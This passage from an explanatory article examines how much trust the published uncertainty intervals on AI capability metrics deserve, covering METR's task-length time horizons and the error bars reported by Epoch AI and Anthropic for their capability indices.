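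The interval for Opus 4.5 extended further above the estimate than below it because there were few long tasks, as was later the case for Opus 4.6. The first suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and some redraws would have left out most of those that Opus 4.5 had failed. In those redraws, the curve stayed high up to the longest tasks and crossed 50% at a much greater task length. The lower end was more certain because every redraw kept many of the shorter tasks, which the model usually passed.

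On the January 2026 suite, Opus 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes, so the upper end was now 2.3 times the estimate. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table compares five models on the two suites, with horizons and intervals in minutes. In January, METR gave the first interval for Opus 4.5 as 110 to 1,268 minutes, slightly wider than the one it had announced.

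| Model | First suite | January 2026 suite | Upper end ÷ lower end, first suite | Upper end ÷ lower end, January suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | 11.5 | 4.3 |

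The suite grew by a third, but only the interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon became much narrower. The intervals for the other models stayed about as wide as before, at roughly a factor of two in each direction. A day-long task adds almost nothing to what is known about GPT-4, which would fail it on any plausible estimate of its horizon, but it is informative about Opus 4.5, which might pass or fail.

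The narrower interval also relies on estimates of how long the new tasks take people. METR had successfully timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. The bootstrap treats every length as exact, but ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%.

### What a handful of tasks can do

In December 2025 a critic found that only 14 tasks in the first suite took people between one and four hours. The best models' horizons had climbed through that range during 2025, so much of the year's apparent progress depended on those 14 tasks. Passing two more of them would raise a model's success rate in that range by 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours but none of those of two to four hours, of which there were about six, most of them cybersecurity exercises. The critic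 suspected that Anthropic, the model's developer, had held back on cybersecurity training for safety reasons. If so, the model's horizon of about an hour partly reflected that decision.

The critic also pointed out that descriptions of most of the tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on the same kinds of task, even without meaning to.

METR conceded much of this. Kwa wrote in a January 2026 clarification for METR that the number of tasks had originally been adequate but was becoming a problem, because the suite lacked tasks of more than two hours. METR had preferred a few good tasks to many poor ones, since building tasks and timing people on them is expensive. He also granted that developers train heavily on tasks that a program can grade, which makes it hard to build a benchmark from such tasks without overstating real-world performance. He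 argued that the long-run slope was what mattered. This answers the criticism for the six-year trend, which depends on tasks of every length, but is less convincing for the pace within 2025, because the time horizons of all that year's leading models were rising through the same range, where the suite has few tasks.

One model's estimated time horizon can depend heavily on which tasks are in the sample. In March 2026, METR refitted the curves without the 34 of the 228 tasks whose statements and solutions are public. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

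Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks rated at eight hours each. The January suite includes five of these tasks, and Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on four of them.

| Public RE-Bench task | Passed by Opus 4.5 | Passed by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Solving programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
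| Small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

METR regards Opus 4.6's scores on the RE-Bench tasks as legitimate, rather than the result of training on the published solutions, for three reasons. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. The tasks also involve optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at in general.

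That leaves two defensible horizons for the same model, and METR agrees that using only private tasks would have been a reasonable choice. The gap between them is about three-quarters of a doubling, or nearly five months of progress at the long-run rate. Which figure is more correct depends on how much optimisation work a software suite ought to contain. Both lie inside the model's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the lower one should not surprise a reader who took the interval seriously.

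### Past the longest tasks

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026. It estimated the model's time horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks in the suite were 16 hours or longer. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval, which is almost twice that, depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

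Five tasks are barely enough to distinguish one long horizon from another. Suppose they take 20 hours each and β is 0.6. A model with a 16-hour horizon would pass 2.3 of them on average, and a model with a 64-hour horizon would pass 3.3. A fourfold difference in the horizon changes the average number of passes by one, and luck in which five tasks the suite contains can easily change a model's result by as much.

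Shorter tasks separate the two models somewhat better. On 26 ten-hour tasks, the models would pass about 15 and 20 on average, with a typical error of 2.5 if the tasks are unrelated. But using ten-hour tasks to distinguish a 16-hour horizon from a 64-hour one means relying on the curve well beyond the task lengths at which anyone has checked it, and other curves can fit the same results. If a model passes every task, the fit keeps improving as h grows, so no finite horizon fits best.

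METR says "at least" 16 hours because its task suite provides very little evidence about longer time horizons. The model's horizon could still be shorter than 16 hours. The interval goes down to 8.5 hours because another sample of tasks from the same source could have included more that the model fails. The published figure is best read as a fitted value that has reached the limit of the suite.

Such a value can't go into a trend line as if it were a measurement. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents and the software business, extrapolates METR's data and follows METR's rule of omitting models with 50% horizons above 16 hours. This avoids giving false precision to the newest points, but it removes only models with high values, so if several recent models fall in that group, the fitted line will tend to be too shallow. Recording each of them as "16 hours or more"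 in the fit would keep some of the information.

At the start of September 2026, Mythos Preview was still the latest addition to METR's tracker. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) presents METR's results on the extended suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is longer than any task in the January suite.

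Adding many tasks of that length is hard because timing people on them takes so many hours. METR typically has about four people attempt a task. Four attempts at each of twenty 40-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than the 2,529 hours of human work that Kwa and colleagues recorded for their whole original suite.

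## What the published error bars measure

Suppose, as a simple case, that errors are independent and a model's capability score has a standard error of one ECI point. The method Ho and colleagues used in 2025 would give an error bar of about 7.3 points to either side of the estimate. The method in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview would give about 1.0 point each way, and Epoch AI's current method about 1.6. Apart from their lengths, the three bars would look alike on a chart.

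| | Ho and colleagues | Anthropic | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | One model's capability | Which benchmarks enter the fit | Every capability, difficulty, slope and noise level at once |
| What stays fixed | The scores, and possibly all other values in the fit | The remaining scores, and the list from which the benchmarks come | The scores, the shape of the curve, the independence of benchmarks |
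| Stated level | None | 95% | 90% |
| Reach of the bar if the standard error is 1 point | 7.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

### A 5% rise in the loss

Ho and colleagues got their error bars from a sensitivity analysis. Starting from the best fit, they moved one model's capability away from its fitted value until the loss, which is the sum of squared gaps between expected and observed scores, had risen by 5%. The bar ends at that point. They attached no confidence level to it, and the 5% rule doesn't involve probability.

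We can still translate the bar into standard errors if we assume that the errors in the scores are independent and share one typical size, s. The fit had 1,324 scores and 253 values free to vary, which are the 255 unknowns less the two that the scale's conventions settle. At the best fit, the loss is then about (1,324 − 253) × s², or 1,071 s². Moving a capability by k standard errors raises the loss by k²s². The bar therefore ends where

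k²s² = 0.05 × 1,071 s²

which gives k = √53.6 = 7.3. A 95% confidence interval would end at k = 1.96, where the loss has risen by only 0.36%.

Ho and colleagues don't say whether they refitted the other values after each move. If they did, the 7.3 is measured in ordinary standard errors. If they held the other values fixed, it is measured in a smaller standard error, the one the capability estimate would have if every benchmark's difficulty and slope were known exactly. In that case, the bar would match a 95% interval only if uncertainty about the benchmarks made the full standard error 3.7 times as large as the smaller one. The multiple would also change if the loss included the fit's penalty on large values.

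The 5% applies to the total loss from all 179 models, so the length of one model's error bar depends on how much data there is about the others. An average model contributes about 0.56% of the loss, so its squared gaps have to grow roughly tenfold before the total rises by 5%. Doubling the number of other models would lengthen its bar by about 40% even with no new data about that model, whereas a confidence interval would not widen for that reason.

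Within one chart, the bars can still be compared, since a bar twice as long means about twice the standard error. But the same paper has a second chart of capabilities, where the bars show how far the values move when a different benchmark sets the scale's zero point and unit. The text describes these bars as standard deviations, while the caption describes them as ranges.

### Refitting on four-fifths of the benchmarks

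Anthropic's version of the index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To get its error bars, the company refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Each model's error bar covers the middle 95% of its 100 scores.

The published error bars measure how much a score would change if Anthropic had a somewhat shorter list of benchmarks. A standard error instead measures how much the score would change with a completely new set of benchmarks of the same size. Any two of Anthropic's subsets share about 80% of their benchmarks, so their results are bound to be similar.

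For a plain average, we can calculate how much too similar they are. Let each of n benchmarks give an independent estimate of a model's capability with variance v. The average of all n has variance v/n, and its standard error is the square root of that. Now drop a random fifth. The full average is a mixture of the two parts:

full average = 0.8 × kept average + 0.2 × dropped average

Subtracting the full average from the kept average gives

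kept average − full average = 0.2 × (kept average − dropped average)

The kept average has variance v/(0.8n) and the dropped average has variance v/(0.2n). They share no benchmarks, so their variances add, and the difference between them has variance 6.25 v/n. Each refit differs from the full average by 0.2 times that difference, so the refits have variance 0.2² × 6.25 v/n = 0.25 v/n around the full average. Their standard deviation is therefore half the standard error.

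If 100 benchmarks each place a model with an error of 10 points, the standard error of their average is 1 point, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 points each way. Averages over random subsets of 80 of these benchmarks have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the middle 95% of them extends 0.98 points each way. That narrower interval would contain the true value about 67% of the time.

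When each refit keeps a share f of the benchmarks, the spread of the refits is √((1 − f)/f) standard errors.

| Share of benchmarks kept | Spread of refits, in standard errors | How often a "95%" range contains the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | 49% |
| 80% | 0.50 | 67% |
| Two-thirds | 0.71 | 83% |
| Half | 1.00 | 95% |

Ho and colleagues used the same technique to check their growth rate. Over 100 random selections of benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54 units a year on their original scale, with what they call a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.64. They don't report what fraction of the benchmarks they dropped, so the formula can't convert that range into a standard error.

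Doubling the length of Anthropic's bars would give a rough 95% interval if the index were a plain average, the benchmarks were independent draws from a large pool, and no small group of them dominated the result. The index is not a plain average, because each refit re-estimates every difficulty and slope, and some benchmarks count much more than others. Doubling still works reasonably well with unequal weights when many benchmarks contribute, but Anthropic finds that most of its benchmarks are below the level of Claude Mythos Preview. If only five were hard enough to place the model, a third of the refits would keep all five and the rest would lose at least one. The 100 scores could then fall into clumps, and no simple correction would be reliable.

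Groups of similar benchmarks make the error bars too short. If three benchmarks test nearly the same skill, dropping a random fifth of the benchmarks will remove all three in fewer than one refit in a hundred, so the refits almost never show how the model would score without that skill. METR's bootstrap addresses this by resampling whole families of tasks. With only 100 refits, each end of a 95% range also depends on the two or three most extreme scores on that side, and repeating the 100 refits would typically move each end by about a seventh of its distance from the centre.

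Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the selection of benchmarks, and that another reasonable selection could emphasize or play down the model's strengths. The error bars capture only part of this uncertainty, because every subset comes from benchmarks the company already tracks. If none of those benchmarks tests a skill, all 100 refits leave it out.

### What a 90% credible interval takes for granted

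*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists better-justified uncertainty estimates among the benefits of Epoch AI's change of method. The 90% probability stated for each interval holds only if the model's priors, curve and description of the noise are right. A 95% interval from the same fit would be about a fifth wider.

Readers of older tables can't always tell whether an interval is a confidence interval or a credible interval. One Epoch AI table of leading models lists OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6, with a "90% CI" of 133.0 to 138.0. "CI" can stand for either, and Epoch AI has computed its intervals both by bootstrap and by Bayesian fit.

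A Bayesian credible interval leaves out uncertainty about anything the fit treats as known. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian re-analysis of time horizons, acknowledges that its credible intervals are too narrow because they treat human task times as exact. In the ECI, the priors on capability matter little for a model with several middling scores, since they are flat over a very wide range. The assumptions about noise, such as how perfect scores are treated, matter more.

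Epoch AI's clipping turns a score of 100% into 99.9%. The choice of 99.9% matters because the likelihood depends on the logarithm of the distance from 100%, which changes a great deal between 99%, 99.9% and 99.99%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a noise level of 0.1, a single perfect score, considered alone, fits best with a capability 21 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Clipping to 99% would reduce this to 17 points, and clipping to 99.99% would raise it to 23. A model's other scores dilute the effect, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the choice affects the published index.

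When a model has results under several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, Epoch AI uses the highest score on each benchmark, in line with its aim of capturing the upper end of what a model can do. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If three settings are equally good and each score has an error of 5 percentage points, the highest will be about 4 points too high on average. The fit treats it as an ordinary score. Anthropic instead treats each setting as a separate model.

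The assumption that benchmarks are independent probably has the largest effect on the length of the interval. It ignores a model's strength or weakness across a whole field. Suppose a model has scores on eight equally informative benchmarks, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.1. The real error in the capability estimate is then 1.3 times the error calculated under independence, and a 90% interval contains the model's general capability only 79% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, the real error is 1.8 times as large, and the interval contains the model's general capability only 65% of the time. The correlations are invented, and the calculation covers only the part of the interval that comes from score noise.

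Epoch AI checks that its program has sampled the fit properly by running four separate sequences of draws and requiring them to agree closely. Passing this test means that the interval follows correctly from the assumptions. The test can't detect wrong assumptions, because all four sequences share them.

### Testing an interval by its coverage

An interval's coverage is how often intervals built the same way contain the value they are meant to contain. For 90% intervals, this should be about 90 times out of 100. If coverage is much lower, the intervals are too narrow, and if it is much higher, they are wider than necessary.

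A model's true capability can't be observed, so nobody can check directly whether a published interval contains it. Researchers can instead simulate data from known values and check how often the intervals contain those values. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a simulation for a related statistical model, using 100 to 200 simulated families of language models. The 95% intervals contained the true values close to 95% of the time for the main parameters, and slightly more often in some cases with only 100 families. The rate was less steady for some of the other parameters. Such a simulation checks the mathematics of the intervals only on data that satisfy the fit's assumptions, and real scores may not satisfy them.

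The other way to test the error bars is to hold back some real results, refit without them, and count how many fall inside their predicted ranges. Ho and colleagues held back scores to compare how far two curves' predictions missed, which doesn't test whether the error bars are the right length. This test also needs many results. With 20 held-out scores and intervals that really do contain 90% of results, finding anywhere from 16 to 20 scores inside their intervals would be unremarkable.

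Even a large test of this kind gives limited evidence about the capability interval, because the range for a single held-out score must include the noise in that score, which may be far larger than the uncertainty about the model's capability. Suppose the noise is 10 percentage points, and the fit allows another 3 points for error in the capability. If that error is really 6 points, twice what the fit allows, the predicted 90% ranges will still contain 86% of the held-out scores. Holding back all of a model's scores in one field would be a harder test, because a strength in that field would push them all in the same direction.

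### Calibration on individual questions

*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) tested uncertainty estimates on withheld answers to single questions. The data covered 12 models and 29,309 questions from 11 benchmarks. A neural network first found the best-fitting values for each model's ability and each question's difficulty and discrimination. Discrimination is the question-level equivalent of a benchmark's slope. The paper then applied a Laplace approximation to some of these values, placing a bell-shaped distribution around them with a width based on how quickly the fit worsens as they change.

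Mandujano Reyes measured calibration on 5,000 withheld answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong and counting how many fall inside an interval would tell us little. If the predictions are well calibrated, a model should correctly answer about 70% of the questions it was predicted to have a 70% chance of getting right. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted chance and the observed share of correct answers. The table also reports log-loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily. Lower is better for both.

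| Values allowed to vary | Calibration error | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ability only | 0.05–0.07 | 0.258 |
| Difficulty only | about 0.08 | 0.293 |
| Difficulty and discrimination | 0.18–0.26 | 0.383 |

Holding the questions' difficulties fixed did not harm calibration. Calibration was best when only ability varied and every property of the questions stayed fixed. It failed when difficulty and discrimination varied together, even with ten times as much data to fit the distribution. Fixing discrimination again restored calibration.

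This happens because the curve multiplies discrimination by the gap between ability and difficulty, so uncertainty in discrimination compounds uncertainty in difficulty. For example, if a question has a discrimination of 1 and a model's ability is 3 units above the question's difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 95%, ignoring guessing. Averaging over an uncertainty of 1 unit in difficulty lowers that chance to 93%, and including an uncertainty of 0.5 in discrimination lowers it to 88%.

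Over thousands of questions, this pulls predictions towards 50%. Mandujano Reyes found this pattern in the withheld answers when abilities, difficulties and discriminations all varied. Questions with a high predicted chance of success were answered correctly more often than predicted, and questions with a low one less often, so the uncertainty was too large. In real data the two quantities are also linked, so some combinations fit the answers far better than others. A bell-shaped approximation can spread probability over combinations that are very unlikely given the answers.

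Holding the discriminations fixed therefore compensates for a problem with this approximation, but their values remain uncertain. The same product appears in the ECI's curve, where Epoch AI lets difficulty and slope vary together. The failure may not occur there, because Epoch AI's program draws from the fitted distribution without forcing it into a bell shape.

Treating difficulties as exact also made 88% of the questions appear to provide almost no information at the strongest model's ability. The figure fell to 6.5% when Mandujano Reyes averaged over the uncertainty in difficulty. A question that looks far too easy at its estimated difficulty might be somewhat harder, and then it would help measure the model's ability.

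The intervals for ability could be wrong even though the predictions for withheld answers were well calibrated. The fit put the probability that one model was more able than the other above 95% for only 2 of the 66 pairs of models. A shortage of questions can't explain such wide intervals, because a model's accuracy on 29,309 independent questions would have a standard error of at most 0.3 percentage points. Letting ability vary improved the log-loss from 0.285 to 0.258, which suggests that the network's original predictions were overconfident. Part of the width may compensate for that overconfidence instead of measuring what is unknown about each model. The withheld answers also came from the same 12 models and the same questions as the rest, so the test provides no evidence about how the intervals would hold up on a new benchmark.

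## How the choice of curve and errors in task difficulty move the estimate

METR's bootstrap redraws the tasks, but every refit uses the same type of curve and the same recorded task lengths. An unsuitable curve or an inaccurate task length can therefore shift a model's estimated horizon by an amount that the interval barely reflects. METR (2026) examined the size of these shifts in a March 2026 research note, shortly after finding a mistake in its own fit.

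### A penalty on steep curves

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program did not simply look for the horizon h and steepness β that best explained a model's passes and fails. It looked for the values that maximized

10 × log-likelihood − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well a curve fits the results. The second term is a regularization penalty, which statisticians often use to keep a curve from fitting noise. Here it penalized steep curves, so every model's curve was shallower than its results warranted.

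Flattening a curve also moves its 50% point, because the fit still has to match the model's overall success rate. In a suite with tasks spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, a model with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.7 would pass 87% of the tasks. If a penalty lowers β to 0.6, the predicted success rate on tasks shorter than 12 hours falls. Nearly all the tasks are shorter than that, so the horizon has to rise to about 15 hours to bring the average back to 87%. Removing the penalty would lower the horizon by about a fifth.

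For a model with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, close to the middle of this range, the same change in β moves the horizon by only 1%. Flattening the curve lowers the predicted success rate on shorter tasks and raises it on longer ones, and the two effects nearly cancel.

METR's actual correction followed this pattern. It cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. It changed the 80% horizons of earlier models more, as the example would suggest. In the example, the penalty lowers the 80% horizon of the 3.5-minute model by 29% but that of the 12-hour model by only 8%, because the shift of the 12-hour model's curve to the right offsets most of the effect of its flattening. METR's program still contains the penalty, but it now multiplies the log-likelihood by 100,000 instead of 10, so the penalty has no practical effect.

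### Failures on very easy tasks

Even with the penalty removed, the curves were not as steep as they might be, because AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and a logistic curve fits such failures very poorly.

If a model has a 12-hour horizon, a curve with a β of 1 gives it a 99.98% chance of success on a ten-second task. A failure on that task lowers the log-likelihood by 8.4, about twelve times as much as a failure on a task with a 50% chance. With a β of 0.6, the predicted chance is 99.3% and a failure lowers the log-likelihood by only 5.0. A few such failures can therefore make the fitted curve shallow, even if a shallow curve describes the long tasks less well. The shallow curve raises a strong model's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon, as the penalty did.

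METR tested this by altering the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. These figures imply that β rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

Only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell substantially. It was the strongest model on the tracker at the time, and the suite's longest tasks provided so little evidence that results on tasks of a few seconds helped determine where its curve crossed 50%.

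### Other curves for the same results

One remedy is to cap the predicted chance of success. METR tried multiplying the logistic curve by 0.995, so that the predicted failure rate is at least one in 200 even for the easiest task. A single failure can then add at most 5.3 to the log loss. METR drew on research into human error rates in trivial tasks when choosing 0.995, but says it did not consider the exact value carefully.

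METR also tried curves that approach 100% more slowly. It tried fits that minimize squared error too, which limits the influence of any single surprising failure. Another variant keeps the logistic curve but gives every model the same β. Other methods assume no particular formula, such as one that averages the success rate over tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods span a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for most other models varied less. Among recent models, alternative curves tended to lower the 50% horizon, by up to 35%, and raise the 80% horizon, by up to 100%, so METR's standard curve gives estimates near one end of each range.

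METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, refitting each curve and checking its predictions for the missing family. The logistic curve with a single slope, β, shared across models predicted best by both squared error and log-loss. Estimating a separate slope from each model's limited number of informative results seems to add more noise than it removes. METR found that predictions kept improving as it pulled the slopes more strongly towards their average, whereas the old penalty had pulled them towards zero.

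With the shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below METR's headline figure. The shared-slope curve predicted unseen results better than the standard curve, but the standard curve and several others came close, so the evidence for the lower figure is moderate.

A good fit also does little to explain why success falls with task length. Some analysts fitted a Weibull curve, a standard formula for survival times, and concluded that a model's risk of failure per minute declines as it works through a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve can't support this conclusion. When β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant but different failure rates produces exactly the same curve. Suppose a model's chance of still being on course halves every hour on one type of task and every ten hours on another, with equal numbers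 of each. The combined success rate drops by 28% in the first hour but by only about 7% an hour after ten hours, because almost all the remaining successes are on the second type, even though the risk within each task stays constant. Analysts who extend the curve to longer tasks therefore can't use how models fail within a task to justify its shape.

### Errors in the recorded task lengths

All these curves are fitted as if the human time for each task were exact. When several people complete a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times. If nobody has completed it, a researcher estimates how long it would take a person, sometimes after consulting an expert.

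METR measured the noise in single timings using tasks that several people had completed, and the noise in estimates using tasks that someone had estimated before anyone completed them. About 80% of single timings fall within a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. Averaging four successful timings would reduce the factor of 3 to about 1.6, but most of the lengths that matter for the strongest models are estimates.

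Noise of this kind makes the longest tasks look longer than they are. A task can have a high recorded length because it is long or because someone overestimated it, so overestimates are more common among the tasks with the longest recorded lengths. For example, suppose true lengths follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one hour, with a standard deviation of a factor of 7.4. With METR's figure for the noise in estimates, a task recorded as 24 hours would typically take about 12. A model that passes half of such tasks would get a horizon of 24 hours when it should be about 12.

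Errors in recorded task length tend to lower the 80% horizon. If a four-hour task is recorded as one hour, a model may fail it and appear unreliable on one-hour tasks. The opposite mistake, recording a 15-minute task as one hour, matters less because the model would probably have passed a true one-hour task.

As a simple check, METR lowered every task length above eight hours to eight hours. This cut the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, so gross overestimates of the longest tasks can't be the main reason for the long horizons. The cap doesn't correct other errors, such as a two-hour task recorded as taking six hours.

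### Correcting for noise by adding more

Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, estimates the effect of noise by adding further noise and watching what happens. METR multiplied the recorded lengths by random factors, refitted the curve, and repeated this 200 times at each of several noise levels. It then fitted

horizon with added noise / observed horizon = e^(kλ)

where λ is the variance of the added noise relative to the noise already present, and k describes how fast the horizon grows. At λ = 1, the data contain twice their original noise variance. Setting λ to −1 removes the original noise, at least on paper, and gives

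corrected horizon = observed horizon × e^(−k)

If doubling the noise variance raises a 12-hour horizon to 18 hours, for instance, the corrected value is 8 hours.

The table shows the corrections for Opus 4.6. METR gives the corrected horizons and the percentage changes, from which the uncorrected column follows.

| Curve | 50% horizon, uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
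| Standard logistic | about 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | about 11 h | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic with shared slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

The correction cuts the standard logistic horizon by 36% on the full suite and by 26% on the private tasks. METR puts the likely reduction at 25 to 40%. The shared-slope horizon hardly changes, and after correction the four curves give horizons within about an hour of one another. Much of the disagreement between the curves may therefore come from how noisy task lengths affect each one. For models before Opus 4.5, the noise had no substantial effect on 50% horizons.

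These figures are averages of widely varying results. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the middle 95% of results for Opus 4.6 ranged from no change to a 150% increase. Applying the correction to each end of that range lowers the estimate by 0 to 60%. METR calls neither the cap nor SIMEX conclusive.

The correction also depends on the type of error. METR assumes classical error, in which each recorded length is the true length multiplied by random noise. With Berkson error, the true lengths scatter around the recorded one. This might happen if an expert assigned eight hours to a group of similar tasks that take between four and sixteen. Eight hours would then be right on average, and the longest recorded lengths would not tend to be too high. If the scatter is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, it flattens the success curve but does not move its 50% point.

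SIMEX can't distinguish classical error from Berkson error. Zhao points out that added noise raises the SIMEX curve under either type, so extrapolating back overcorrects if the error is Berkson. Stopwatch timings probably have mostly classical error. Expert estimates, which supply most of the longest task lengths, could have some of each, so the true correction for Opus 4.6 may be smaller than 36%. The problem is unlikely to disappear with suites of longer tasks, because people can time fewer of them.

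### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Even perfectly measured human times might be a poor guide to how hard tasks are for AI models. In METR's curve, every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 models on the January suite.

They started from the shared-slope logistic curve. On a scale where the chance of success p becomes log odds, it is a straight line:

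ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

Here a is the model's ability, b the slope shared by all models, and t the task length. The first alternative replaces log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. Its shape is fitted to the data, but it can never decrease. Every model shares the same f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI.

Nguyen and Fithian's second alternative also lets individual tasks and whole families of tasks be harder or easier than their length suggests. It is a form of item response theory in which human time helps predict each task's difficulty. They get a horizon from it by averaging the chance of success over the difficulties that a new task of a given length might have.

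The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's suite, 25-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than 3-minute tasks. So a rise in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes represents much less progress than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

A flat stretch also makes horizons within it hard to determine. If difficulty rises a tenth as fast there as elsewhere, an error in estimated ability that would change a horizon elsewhere by 10% changes a horizon in the flat stretch by a factor of 2.6. For six models with METR horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new fits changed the estimates substantially, moving some outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

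To test the new fits, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They used four scores, two for the predicted chances of success and two for the 50% and 80% horizons directly. The horizon scores penalize failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and passes on longer ones. They weighted the tasks in three ways, which gave twelve comparisons. Both new fits had better average scores than the shared-slope curve in all twelve, and the shared-slope curve scored better than METR's standard curve in all but one. The improvement came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual models, the difference was too uncertain to show which fit was better.

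METR had also tried splines and found no improvement, but it fitted a separate spline to each model. Nguyen and Fithian think that explains the difference, since the shape of a shared spline can be estimated from all 26 models at once.

*BRIDGE* (2026) reports a simpler relationship, an item-response fit in which a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time accounts for 81% of the variation across METR's tasks. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is compatible with this fit, because that interval covers only about a quarter of the logarithmic range from one second to 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian also find that human time predicts difficulty well over the whole suite. But they assume METR's human times are sound, so badly timed tasks or an unusual mix of tasks could explain part of the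 flat stretch.

They also found that the abilities from their item-response fit, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from their own fit do. METR's figure for a GPT-4-era model may therefore be a good measure of the model's general ability on the suite but a poor estimate of the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

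### Whether the published intervals are wide enough

METR concludes that reasonable changes to the fit generally leave a model's horizon inside its published interval, and that the choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty. Each change on its own keeps the estimate for Opus 4.6 inside its interval, but that interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate can still move a long way. Combining changes can push it slightly below the interval. With the noise correction and only private tasks, the Weibull curve gives 5 hours 13 minutes and the logistic curve with a ceiling gives 5 hours 9 minutes.

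A confidence interval allows for errors in either direction, but most of METR's alternatives lower the horizons of recent models. If the 36% noise correction were right and applied equally to the whole interval, both ends of the published interval for Opus 4.6 would be too high, and the corrected range would be roughly 3.4 to 42 hours.

For models with horizons of a few minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's results are an exception to METR's conclusion. The published intervals for these models are much narrower, about a factor of two in each direction. The bootstrap does not reveal the flat stretch, because most redraws of the tasks contain it and every refit puts a straight line through it.

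This problem affects the strongest models less, because Nguyen and Fithian's fits for them nearly coincide with the shared-slope curve. That agreement holds only for the task lengths in the suite. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If another flat stretch begins there, a small gain in ability would produce a very large jump in the horizon, while a steep stretch would make real progress look like stagnation.

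## Errors that refitting the same data does not reveal

Refitting on redrawn data can't reveal an error that pushes every result in the same direction, as the faulty tape measure did in the basketball example. Statisticians call this systematic error, or bias.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe a model's score on a test question as a sum:

score = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

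A model's answers can depend on its settings, such as how much randomness it uses when choosing words, on context, such as standing instructions it receives before the question, and on how the question is worded. Random errors tend to cancel over many questions, but the effects of these choices may not, because an evaluator usually keeps the same settings and instructions throughout a test and words each question only one way.

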